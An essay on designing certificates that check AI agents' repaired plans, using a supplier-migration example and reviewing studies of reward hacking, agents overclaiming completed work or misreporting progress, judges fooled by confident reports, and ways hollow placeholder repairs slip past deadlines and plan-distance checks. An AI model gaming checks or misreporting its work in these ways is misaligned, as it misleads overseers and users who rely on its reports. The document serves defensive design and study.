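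Rahman and colleagues also tried doing without a scorer, treating the most common answer among the model's own 16 attempts as correct. After about 150 steps, the model was giving the same wrong answer every time and earning full reward. Asking the same agent several times whether a repair is correct therefore gives weak evidence at best, and the evidence is worthless if the agent earns approval by agreeing with itself.

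These two studies are good evidence that the models were optimizing for the score rather than for correct answers. The score rose while true accuracy fell, and when the researchers changed the scoring formula, the models changed how they raised the score, writing more steps under one formula and a single step under another. Models that were simply bad at mathematics would not have followed the formula so closely. The models were small, with at most around 7 billion parameters, and they were solving mathematics problems, not repairing plans. The formulas would work the same way for an agent, though, so a progress score for a repaired plan should not depend on how many steps the agent divides the work into.

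### Paying for steps only when the task succeeds

An obvious response is to reward intermediate steps only if the whole task succeeds. Verma (2026) recommends this, with reservations, in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book-length account of training runs on small budgets. Verma warns that if filling in a form field earns points by itself, a web agent will fill in fields over and over and never submit the form. This warning does not come from an experiment, but Verma did observe something similar in an agent trained to answer questions by searching. Its reward was the sum of terms for correct answers, basing answers on retrieved text, keeping costs down and avoiding redundant searches. The terms other than correctness improved and the total looked good, but the share of exactly correct answers fell.

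The change that worked was to multiply the side terms by a gate:

$$R = R_{\text{goal}} + g(R_{\text{goal}}) \cdot R_{\text{side}}.$$

The gate $g$ is close to zero when the answer is wrong, so good search habits earn little reward unless they lead to a correct answer.

Early in training, a strict gate can leave the agent with nothing to learn from, because every run earns zero for its intermediate steps if the agent never completes the task. Verma therefore splits the rewards. Rewards for valid tool calls and penalties for unsafe actions or loops apply in every run. Rewards for progress apply when a program has verified that progress in the state of the task. For example, the agent earns them if a form contains the correct values, but not for clicking on the fields. Rewards for efficiency apply only after success or confirmed progress.

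A strict gate makes it harder for a beginner to learn, but this doesn't matter for a certificate, which isn't needed for teaching beginners. Certificates have a different problem, because a manager deciding at 14:00 whether a repair may continue cannot wait for the result at 18:00. Verma's verified progress is the best guide for that decision. In the supplier migration, this means a separate count of usable records in the new system.

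### Agents that report their own progress

Many agent frameworks have no separate measurement of progress and let the model's own signals help decide whether to continue or stop. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested the accuracy of these signals in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. They used a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks and required the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read the resulting state.

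Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually omitted the tag. Among those that did report, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time mid-task. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed, and only 10% to 18% indicated completion too early. Some newer models did well mid-task but poorly after finishing. Once Wang and colleagues allowed for a formatting quirk, GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but only 48% of the time after finishing, when it tended to report that work remained.

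Most of these errors understate progress, whereas an agent trying to pass a progress check would exaggerate it, so they look like poor reporting. A second test by Wang and colleagues further supports this. It used 12 scripted scenarios, which let them choose where to place the reporting requirement, and many of the failures were missing reports or tool calls made in place of reports. Stating the true stage in the prompt generally didn't close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't be the whole explanation.

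In the scripted test, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Because both changes were made together, the result does not show the effect of losing a tool on its own. Many of the models may have meant "my part is finished", which would be reasonable to say to a colleague, but a program that reads the tag would still stop the task. Plan repair often involves the same two changes, with a tool failing and the rest of the work going elsewhere, so self-reported completion may be least reliable when a certificate has to be issued.

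### Claims of complete work

In other studies, the errors tend to overstate success. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of proofs. All the files in a job fitted into each model's context window, the text it can take in at once, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They then checked the tool records to see which files had reached the model, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the tool output.

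Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one required file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They told the user the following about those incomplete reviews:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The false claims hid missed defects from users. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

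Requiring the agents to delegate some of the work to subagents increased the number of complete reviews. However, the agents still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Claude Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. There is therefore no reason to trust a subagent's report more than the main agent's.

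The rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five jobs and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined how often agents reported success on tasks they had failed. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for shopping, music and payments, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, and automated tests check what they changed. Agents had reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. The runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and from only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani excluded the other two designs because they always write "success" when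 they finish.

Advani found the same pattern among more recent models in simulated customer service. The models claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and about 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani warns against concluding that this second observer caused the lower rate, since telecom is a single domain that differs from the others in many ways.

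In the fourth study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports on real work from conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The unsupported claims went beyond the agent's evidence, but some may have been true.

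Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success made up 69.3% of these. Users are more likely to challenge some errors than others, so this figure describes only the errors they caught. In one case, an agent repairing a database added code to create the missing tables and reported that they would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, which was all of them. The agent had written code and inferred the result without checking it, which is probably how many false progress reports come about.

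### Error or optimization

None of these four studies trained a model to produce better-looking reports, so unlike the mathematics experiments, none shows optimization against a score. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the misleading reports, since a grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims completeness to one that admits a gap. They note that OpenAI explained false claims by its earlier o3 model in a similar way, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test their explanation and make no claim about intent. A proper test would train the same model with and without a reward for reporting success and compare the reports.

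Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to predict tool outputs learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a judging model, but the predictions were no more accurate. If a company trains its agents on the repairs that its checker approved, the agents' progress reports come under the same pressure, and reports that are careless today could become systematically flattering.

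### Asking another model to check

A second language model could judge from the agent's record whether the report is true. Advani tested how well five models could separate false successes from true ones in the customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result under any prompt was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

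The best judge scored even lower on AppWorld, at 0.54, but this is little evidence that it judged badly. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that admitted failure. Because all of these runs had failed, a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5.

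Yang and colleagues had much better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and a more specific procedure. Their detector picks out each checkable claim in a report, compares it with the tool records and cites evidence for its judgment. On 419 reports it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Asking for evidence claim by claim therefore seems to help a lot. But the detector was scored against human judgments based on the same kind of records, and neither people nor models can tell whether a claim is true when the records don't establish what happened.

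In plan repair, detectors like these are useful for choosing which reports a person should read. Making approval depend on them is riskier, because Cheng and colleagues' repetition detector worked only until a model was trained against it. Advani found that rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style fooled both the classifier and the judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

### What a certificate can take from the agent

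A certificate can safely include an agent's claim if a program can check the claim or if believing it cannot lead to approval. The agent can still contribute plenty under this rule. For the migration, the work could be divided like this.

| What the agent supplies | What the checker does with it |
|---|---|
| The remaining steps and a measure that falls along them | Checks the proof against the approved target condition |
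| The place where evidence can be found, such as a record number | Reads the evidence from the source |
| "These 40 records are not finished" | Keeps them on the list and reads their state |
| "These 560 records are finished" | Counts only those it finds usable in the new system |
| "I reviewed all 1,000 records" | Compares the claim with the log of tool calls |
| "The finance system will do the rest" | Keeps the work on the list until the finance system's result arrives |

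The checker should read the state even when the agent says its work is unfinished. Such admissions are safer to believe than claims of success, but the newer models in Wang and colleagues' study often reported that work remained when none did. A runtime that waits for such an agent to announce completion wastes time and may never record the success. In another of their tests, the task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower when the agent had to report its stage than when the run ended once the agent stopped making tool calls. The agents that had to report their stage also had extra instructions to follow, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

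Tool logs have limits too. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read fewer than half of the lines. A log can prove that an agent skipped a record, but an entry for the record doesn't prove that the agent examined it properly.

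## Setting a deadline that an empty delivery cannot meet

A manager who can't rely on an agent's account of its own progress might set a deadline instead. The requirement that the agent finish eventually is a liveness property, so no record of a run can show that the agent has violated it. A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, so a monitor can report exactly when the agent violates it.

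Formal specifications often express deadlines as timed responses, in which every request must receive an answer within some time $d$. If request $i$ arrives at time $t_i$, an answer to it must occur at some time $u_i$ such that

$$t_i \le u_i \le t_i + d.$$

In the migration, each of the 1,000 supplier records can count as a request. If the manager approved the plan at 10:00, then $t_i$ is 10:00 for every record and $d$ is eight hours.

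A deadline can act as a safety property because time keeps moving whatever the system does, as Henzinger explained in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992). That assumption fails if a runtime measures time in agent steps instead of minutes. If the agent stops acting, the clock stops too, and the deadline never arrives.

A deadline can also be too early for the agent to do the task, which leaves it with only repairs that don't do the task. In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell proved that a program can decide whether any execution could satisfy a set of conditions written in a logic that includes timed responses. If the conditions also state the minimum time each tool needs, the program could in principle warn the manager before approval that nobody can clean the records properly by 18:00.

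### Meeting the deadline without doing the work

If a record counts as answered once it carries the mark "migrated", the hollow repair finishes at 15:00, three hours before the deadline. The honest repair finishes at 17:40, with 20 minutes to spare. An earlier deadline of 17:30 would reject the honest repair and still accept the hollow one. No deadline can accept the honest repair and reject the hollow one, because the hollow one finishes first. An agent that drafted both repairs and chose the one with more slack would choose the placeholders.

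Only the definition of an answer can distinguish the two repairs. A record could count as answered once it passes the payment system's trial run. But the trial takes time, so the condition has to state whether the work or the trial must finish by 18:00. If the trial takes 30 minutes, the manager won't know until 18:10 that the honest repair succeeded.

Checking only at the end also uses up time that an honest repair would need. Suppose the agent can start a repair at 14:00. If it tries placeholders first and fails the trial at 15:30, it has two and a half hours left for an honest repair that takes three hours and 40 minutes. Testing the first ten records as soon as the agent loads them would expose the placeholders much earlier.

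The agent can also gain time by resetting its deadline. Suppose the condition gives each plan eight hours and treats a repaired plan as a new one. A repair at 14:00 moves the deadline to 22:00, another at 21:00 moves it to 05:00, and the agent can keep doing this indefinitely without finishing or being late. The deadline should be set for the approved task, so that a repaired plan gets only the time left. If a repair needs longer, the manager can grant an extension.

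A request that never enters the log can't be counted as late. If the clock for each record starts when the agent opens it, the agent can leave the 600 faulty records unopened and still be on time with every record it did open. If it opens none, it still meets the condition, because there is nothing to check. Starting the clock at approval for every record on a list that the agent cannot edit prevents this.

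An agent can also avoid a deadline by moving work into a category with a later one. Suppose records that need "manual review" are due in 30 days instead of eight hours. The agent can put the 200 hardest records in that category and finish the rest on time. As with exclusions from the list, a record should keep its original deadline until somebody other than the agent confirms the change of category.

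Even when a deadline is well defined, an agent judged only on meeting it has no reason to finish late work, because a record that arrives at 18:05 and a record that never arrives violate the condition equally. The checker should keep late records on the list and measure how late each one is.

### Stopping and finishing

Like a deadline, a limit on attempts, tokens or money guarantees only that the agent will stop. People can easily mistake this for a guarantee that it will finish the task.

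*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a loop with a worker that attempts the task, a check that the worker cannot alter, and a budget. The loop adds 1 to a counter before each attempt and halts when the counter reaches a limit $m$. Nothing lowers the counter, so the loop halts after at most $m$ attempts, provided that each attempt and check finishes.

The loop can also halt early if a measure of progress hasn't changed for $w$ attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a badly chosen measure cannot extend a run past its limit, because the progress rule can only stop the loop, never restart it or raise $m$. A bad measure can still prevent an early halt, as a timestamp does by changing at every attempt. With a limit of ten attempts and $w = 3$, an agent that achieves nothing stops after three attempts if the measure is good and after ten if it is a timestamp.

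Repairs complicate the count. Sending work back to an earlier step gives that step, and every step that depends on it, a fresh set of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore allow at most $R$ rounds of repair in the whole run. If step $v$ may take $m_v$ attempts, the total is at most

$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v.$$

For the eight-step migration, with three attempts per step and two rounds of repair, the limit is $3 \times 24 = 72$ attempts. The manager can calculate this before approving anything. But the repair limit has to apply to the whole run. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other indefinitely, much like an agent that restarts its deadline with every repair.

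One test of the limit used a scripted worker that fixed one faulty record per attempt. With ten attempts allowed, the loop completed batches of up to ten records. On batches of 12 and 16, it stopped after ten attempts with some records still faulty. In another case, a loop used all its allowed attempts on every run because the agent process was returning empty output. The log recorded failed attempts, although the agent had never started work. Neither loop exceeded its limit in any of these runs.

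Completion therefore needs separate verification. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, a run counts as done only if the log contains a passing check verdict for every step. No decision in the procedure depends on the worker's own claim that it has finished. A run that reaches its limit without a pass ends as "halted", which does not indicate whether any of the work was done. The system can also reserve part of the time budget so that an agent that runs out of time still writes a handover. At 18:00, a list of the suppliers that the company cannot yet pay is far more useful to the manager than 600 placeholders.

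This proof of completion is only as reliable as the check behind it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but they had already used the same tests to improve the checks. When they froze the checks and introduced a new kind of damage, the checks accepted 14 of 60 damaged items. These items kept their structure but lost their content, such as a data-processing agreement with clause headings and no clauses. A supplier record with a placeholder in the bank-details field has the same defect.

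A higher attempt limit helps an honest agent with unreliable tools, but it also gives a dishonest agent more chances to get a hollow repair past an imperfect check. If the check wrongly accepts each hollow repair with probability 0.05, independently each time, an agent that submits ten different ones gets at least one accepted with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

A runtime can stop an agent when its work no longer changes, instead of counting attempts. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests this on a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticizes it. The loop converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stops when two revisions in a row barely change those numbers. It stops after six rounds at most, even if the drafts are still changing.

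On 60 questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. It was much worse at finding the best draft. Choosing the best round in hindsight would have raised the quality score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the stopping rules came close to that gain. Returning the first draft scored slightly better than any of the other practical rules. The questions were short and a small language model graded the answers, so longer tasks might reward revision more. A stable answer is a good reason to stop revising, but it isn't evidence that the task is complete, because an agent that keeps proposing the same placeholder repair has also stopped changing its answer.

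### Response-time targets in English health care

There is far more evidence about deadlines for people than for agents, and much of the best comes from the English health service. From 2001, the government published star ratings of hospitals, ambulance services and other health organizations, and managers risked losing their jobs if their organizations missed targets. Bevan and Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

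One target required ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies, known as Category A calls, within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some services managed only 40%. By the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. However, an inspection found that a third of services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. The number of calls fell gradually as response times rose in uncorrected data, but spiked at eight minutes in corrected data. This suggests that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as taking less than eight.

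Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In official figures for 2004/05, 96% of patients stayed no longer than four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported stays that short.

Bevan and Hood describe practices that correspond closely to the gaps in a timed-response condition.

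| What the target left open | What happened in some services |
|---|---|
| When the clock starts | Patients waited in ambulances outside the hospital until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours |
| Who keeps the clock | Ambulance services changed response times that they reported themselves |
| What counts as an answer | Hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, to meet a 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed |
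| Which requests count | Services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as Category A |

The differences in classification made the results hard to compare, and some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases in Category A. The differences don't prove manipulation, since the definition of a life-threatening emergency was unclear.

Targets could also harm work they didn't cover. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which caused 25 patients to lose their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures.

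Later research found a benefit from the four-hour target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that it shortened emergency department stays by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their mortality by 14%. In the 2019 version of the paper, they analysed 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving the department spiked just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times well away from the spike and used it to estimate how long patients near the limit would have waited without the target. They compared treatment and deaths in a similar way, allowing for patients who left before the limit but would have left later without the target.

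Several observations suggest that staff were not simply changing the recorded times. Altered times would probably have had unevenly distributed last digits, and Gruber and colleagues estimated from those digits that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Many hospitals also missed the target by a small margin and paid heavy fines, which they could have avoided by altering a few more records. Admissions, costs and mortality also changed at the four-hour point, along with waiting times.

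The target distorted decisions. Doctors admitted more patients to wards, and the extra patients received so little further treatment that Gruber and colleagues regard their admissions as "placeholders" for meeting the target. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. Yet mortality within 30 days fell, and it fell most among the patient groups whose waits had shortened most. Differences in extra admissions had no such relationship with mortality. Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, seem to explain the fall in mortality, although a column about the study on the economics site VoxEU cautions that this part of the evidence isn't causal.

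The 14% reduction applies to deaths within 30 days, and the effect over a full year was smaller. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, one-year mortality among affected patients fell from 9% to 8.7%, which would mean about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. These estimates depend on the fitted curve and on the assumption that the patients whose waits shortened were typical of those who would otherwise have waited over four hours. Nobody could check the curve against waiting times from before the target, because there were no systematic records of them. The estimates also cover only the effect of the incentive with staffing and technology held constant, not the effect of everything that changed when the target arrived. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, provides further evidence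 of a link between waiting and mortality, citing an analysis of two years of English data to argue that waits much longer than four hours increase deaths among admitted patients.

### Applying the hospital evidence to agents

Anyone running many agents could plot their finishing times and look for a spike just before the deadline. In the health service, both altered ambulance times and faster treatment produced such a spike, so one would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove gaming. A source that doesn't depend on the target gives better evidence, as the patient surveys did. In the migration, the payment system could provide that evidence.

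Hollow repairs might not produce a spike. Ambulance staff had a reason to alter a time only when a response had narrowly missed the limit, but an agent that uses placeholders from the start finishes hours early. An unexpectedly early finish therefore deserves at least as much attention as one at 17:59. An agent that runs short of time could also do the real work at first and switch to placeholders near the end, so the checker should sample the last records as well as the first.

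Timekeeping should be easier to protect from agents than it was from hospitals. The health service got much of its data from the organizations it was rating. But a runtime can itself record the time of approval and of every tool call, and keep those records where the agent has no write permission.

The benefits of a deadline are less likely to carry over. Doctors under pressure still treated their patients, and many of them benefited from being treated earlier, but loading a placeholder three hours early helps nobody. A deadline is worth setting when lateness causes real problems, for instance if the company has to pay its suppliers that evening, but it can't make up for a check that accepts unusable records.

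## Comparing a repaired plan with the approved one

The manager has read and approved a plan for the migration. If the repaired plan is nearly the same, it seems reasonable to assume that it still does what the manager wanted. An intent-preservation certificate can turn this assumption into a check by a program, which computes the plan distance between the two plans and rejects the repair if the distance exceeds a limit.

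Planning researchers had good reason to want repaired plans to stay close to the original, a property Fox and colleagues named plan stability. According to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), they argued that the people who watch an agent and the other agents that work with it rely on its plan being predictable. In one set of their tests, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, compared with 66.0% for planning from scratch.

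*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) lists three kinds of extra work that changing a plan can create. Other agents may have built their own plans around an action that the repair removes, so somebody has to tell them. A supervisor will want an explanation of every action that the repair adds or removes. If the original model of the world was incomplete, somebody may also have to simulate or check the changed parts again.

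These arguments for stability are reasons to prefer the plan closer to the old one when two plans both work. Talamadupula and colleagues define replanning as finding a plan that solves the new problem, subject to constraints from the old plan, so the new plan has to reach the goal however much it differs from the old one. An intent certificate uses similarity as evidence that the plan still serves its purpose, but the arguments for stability don't support that use.

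### Three ways to measure the difference

Fox and colleagues count the actions that appear in one plan but not in the other. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, use a version that runs from 0, when the plans contain the same actions, to 1, when they have none in common. If $A(P)$ is the set of distinct actions in the approved plan $P$ and $A(Q)$ is the set in the repaired plan $Q$, the action-set distance is

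$$\delta_A(P,Q) = 1 - \frac{|A(P)\cap A(Q)|}{|A(P)\cup A(Q)|}.$$

The approved migration plan has eight actions. The honest repair drops the cleaning action and adds three others, so the difference is 4. The two plans share 7 of 11 distinct actions, which gives a distance of $1 - 7/11 \approx 0.36$.

Suppose the cleaning tool has a second, working setting that fills faulty fields with a default value. The hollow repair switches to this setting and changes nothing else. All eight action names stay the same, so the difference is 0. If the comparison includes each action's parameters, "clean by filling" replaces "clean by correcting", so the difference is 2 and the distance is $1 - 7/9 \approx 0.22$. With a limit of 3, the honest repair fails and the hollow one passes, whether or not the comparison includes parameters.

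The action-set distance also ignores order, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out. A plan that archives the old data before exporting it has a distance of 0 from the approved plan.

The second measure compares causal links. A causal link joins two actions through a condition that the first brings about and the second needs, as when cleaning produces the file that loading requires. If $C(P)$ and $C(Q)$ are the sets of links in the two plans, the causal-link distance is

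$$\delta_C(P,Q) = 1 - \frac{|C(P)\cap C(Q)|}{|C(P)\cup C(Q)|}.$$

The third compares the state of the world after each step. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the sets of facts that hold after step $k$ of each plan, let $n$ be the number of steps in the longer plan and let $m$ be the number in the shorter one. The state-sequence distance is

$$\delta_S(P,Q) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(1 - \frac{|p_k\cap q_k|}{|p_k\cup q_k|}\right) + n - m\right].$$

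The term $n - m$ charges the maximum distance for every step that the shorter plan lacks.

To apply all three to the migration, suppose each action supplies one condition that the next action needs, so the approved plan has seven links. Each action also adds one fact to the state, and the last of the three new actions adds the same fact as the original cleaning action. The loading tool accepts records with default values.

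| Distance from the approved plan | Honest repair | Hollow repair, names only | Hollow repair, new setting counted as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action set | 0.36 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Causal link | 0.55 | 0 | 0.44 |
| State sequence | 0.51 | 0 | 0.25 |

The repair that does the task is further from the approved plan on every measure than the one that only passes the checks, so any distance limit that accepts the real repair also accepts the empty one. The real repair's state-sequence distance is higher partly because the plan is longer. Its two extra steps shift every later state out of alignment with the approved plan, even though the work after cleaning is identical.

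Kulkarni and colleagues wanted robots to behave as people expect. Their test subjects labeled each action in a robot's plan as explicable or not, and a regression model learned to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances. A manager who recognized the eight familiar names but none of the three new ones would score the hollow repair 8/8 and the honest repair 7/10. This kind of score is a reasonable way to predict whether a plan will surprise someone. Kulkarni and colleagues also require the plan to achieve its goal, so they don't need the distances to show that it does.

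### Where plan distances go wrong

Researchers developed many plan distances to generate diverse plans, for example to offer a user real alternatives. A distance fails at this if it rates similar plans as different. For an intent certificate, rating different plans as similar is the more dangerous error, but the research on diversity found weaknesses that matter for both uses.

Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, criticize earlier measures for lacking a theoretical basis and for giving inconsistent results on the same plans. This could happen in the migration. Suppose server A is down, so the agent runs the whole plan on server B, and every action lists its server as a parameter. Comparing actions by name alone gives a distance of 0, while including their parameters gives a distance of 1 because no action matches. Neither number reflects that changing servers makes no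 difference to the suppliers. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) likewise argues that structural measures sometimes miss why two plans differ and overlook symmetries between them.

Goldman and Kuter propose measuring how surprising one plan is to someone who already has the other. The exact quantity is not computable, so they approximate it with file compression. If $Z(P)$ is the length of plan $P$ after compression and $PQ$ is the two plans written one after the other, the standard formula for normalized compression distance is

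$$\mathrm{NCD}(P,Q) = \frac{Z(PQ) - \min\{Z(P), Z(Q)\}}{\max\{Z(P), Z(Q)\}}.$$

When $Q$ mostly repeats $P$, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone, so the distance is small. This measure has a better theoretical basis than counting actions, although Goldman and Kuter report weaknesses as well as strengths. It wouldn't help the manager, because the hollow repair changes only one setting in an otherwise identical plan, so the distance would be small.

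Irrelevant actions also distort the distances. If the honest agent also saves a backup and writes two log entries, its difference from the approved plan rises from 4 to 7, although none of these actions affects the result. *Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning* found that two existing metrics could not identify plans with extraneous actions, and recommended also measuring parsimony, which favors shorter plans.

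Padding can also hide a change when the padding is in both plans. Suppose the approved plan had 92 different logging actions as well as the eight real ones. A repair that drops cleaning, loading and reconciliation would keep 97 of the 100 actions, for a distance of 0.03. Without the padding, the distance would be 0.375. An agent that writes the original plan can therefore make later changes look small, and it may do so unintentionally by writing very detailed plans. This padding doesn't affect a plain count of changed actions, but the count here is 3, which is still within the manager's limit.

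Plans with too little detail have the opposite problem. If the approved plan consists of one action, "run the migration script", the agent can rewrite the whole script without changing the plan.

The manager should have the certificate compare each repaired plan with the approved plan, or with a later replacement that a person has approved. If it instead compares each repaired plan with the one just before it, an agent may change three actions at a time until nothing remains of the plan the manager approved.

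In *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, Bryce notes that plans with different actions can be semantically identical, and measures the distance between plans by comparing the landmarks each one satisfies. Landmarks are conditions that plans for a goal have to satisfy along the way, and a disjunctive landmark allows alternatives, such as "tool A or tool B has cleaned the record". Such a measure could count the honest repair as another way of cleaning. But landmarks come from the goal, so if the goal requires only that records be marked "migrated", no landmark will require a correct bank account number.

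Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, use knowledge about the domain to measure the distance between plans. They consider such distances more useful in practice but warn that defining them may take substantial knowledge engineering, which their own method aims to minimize. For the migration, someone could define a distance that treats two ways of correcting a record as equivalent and a placeholder as a serious change. That would work, but the person would have to know what makes a record usable, and could then check for usable records directly.

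### Checking what each step is for

Talamadupula and colleagues propose comparing plans by the commitments they keep instead of the actions they contain. When other people or agents rely on a plan, they usually rely on one of its results, which can be written as a condition on the state of the world. In the migration, the finance department may be counting on paying all 1,000 suppliers that evening. The honest repair keeps this commitment and the hollow repair breaks it, regardless of how far each is from the approved plan.

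Researchers tested whether one kind of constraint could stand in for another by running different approaches to replanning on the same planner. The measures were poor substitutes for one another, and optimizing one worsened results on the others. The researchers also argue that most unexpected changes in the real world make it impossible to keep much of the old plan. A strict similarity limit would therefore reject honest repairs most often after serious failures, when the agent most needs to change the plan.

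The planner treats commitments as soft goals, which it may break at a penalty. This makes sense when the failure has made some commitments impossible to keep. In a certificate, an agent could treat 600 unpaid suppliers as an acceptable penalty, so the manager should state which commitments the agent may not break.

Causal links can also show whether a repair preserves the purpose of the original steps, as long as the checker examines the links themselves and not the distance between two sets of them. Suppose the loading tool requires confirmed bank details, which filling in default values cannot supply. The hollow repair then loses a link it needs, the one from cleaning to loading, yet its causal-link distance from the approved plan falls from 0.44 to $1 - 5/8 \approx 0.38$.

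A better check confirms that, for every condition an action needs, an earlier action supplies it and nothing in between undoes it. The hollow repair fails this check at the loading step, while the honest repair passes because its three new actions together supply confirmed details.

However, if the loading tool accepts any filled field, no action in the plan needs correct details, because the company pays its suppliers only after the plan ends. Planners that use causal links often solve this by ending the plan with a dummy action whose preconditions are the goal conditions. A link must then supply "confirmed bank details for all 1,000 suppliers", and the hollow repair has no such link. The check now depends on someone having written the goal properly.

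### Validation and justification

In 1992, Kambhampati and Hendler applied this idea to hierarchical plans. Their validation structure records each effect the plan relies on, the step that produces it, the condition it satisfies and the step that needs that condition. Zaidins and colleagues describe how graphs of these dependencies helped planners find and patch disruptions. SHOPFixer still uses causal links and the task hierarchy to find the smallest part of a plan that it has to repair.

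An intent certificate should check what the cleaning task supplies to the rest of the plan. In the approved migration plan, the task supplies filled fields to the loading step and confirmed bank details to the goal. A repair may change anything inside the task if it still supplies both. The honest repair does so with three actions in place of one, while the hollow repair supplies only the filled fields. The honest repair therefore has 0 missing dependencies and the hollow repair has 1, so a limit of 0 accepts the honest repair and rejects the hollow one.

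This comparison covers only dependencies that somebody recorded. If the original cleaning tool also merged duplicate suppliers, and the purchasing team relied on that, a repair could omit the merging without breaking a recorded dependency.

Fink and Yang, also in 1992, formally defined when an action is justified, meaning that the plan has a use for it. One of their tests works backwards from the goal and counts an action as justified if it supplies a goal condition or something that another justified action needs. This removes the log entries that inflate plan distance. Under a stricter test, an action is justified only if the plan fails without it, but testing one action at a time can miss redundant pairs. Suppose the agent encrypts the exported file and immediately decrypts it. Removing either action alone breaks the plan, but removing both does not. The strictest test therefore considers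 every group of actions, which Fink and Yang showed is computationally hard in general.

The justification test alone would not catch the hollow repair. Loading fails if the required fields are empty, so filling them with default values counts as justified. The test can also flag actions that people want. Notifying the purchasing team looks redundant if the goal doesn't mention it.

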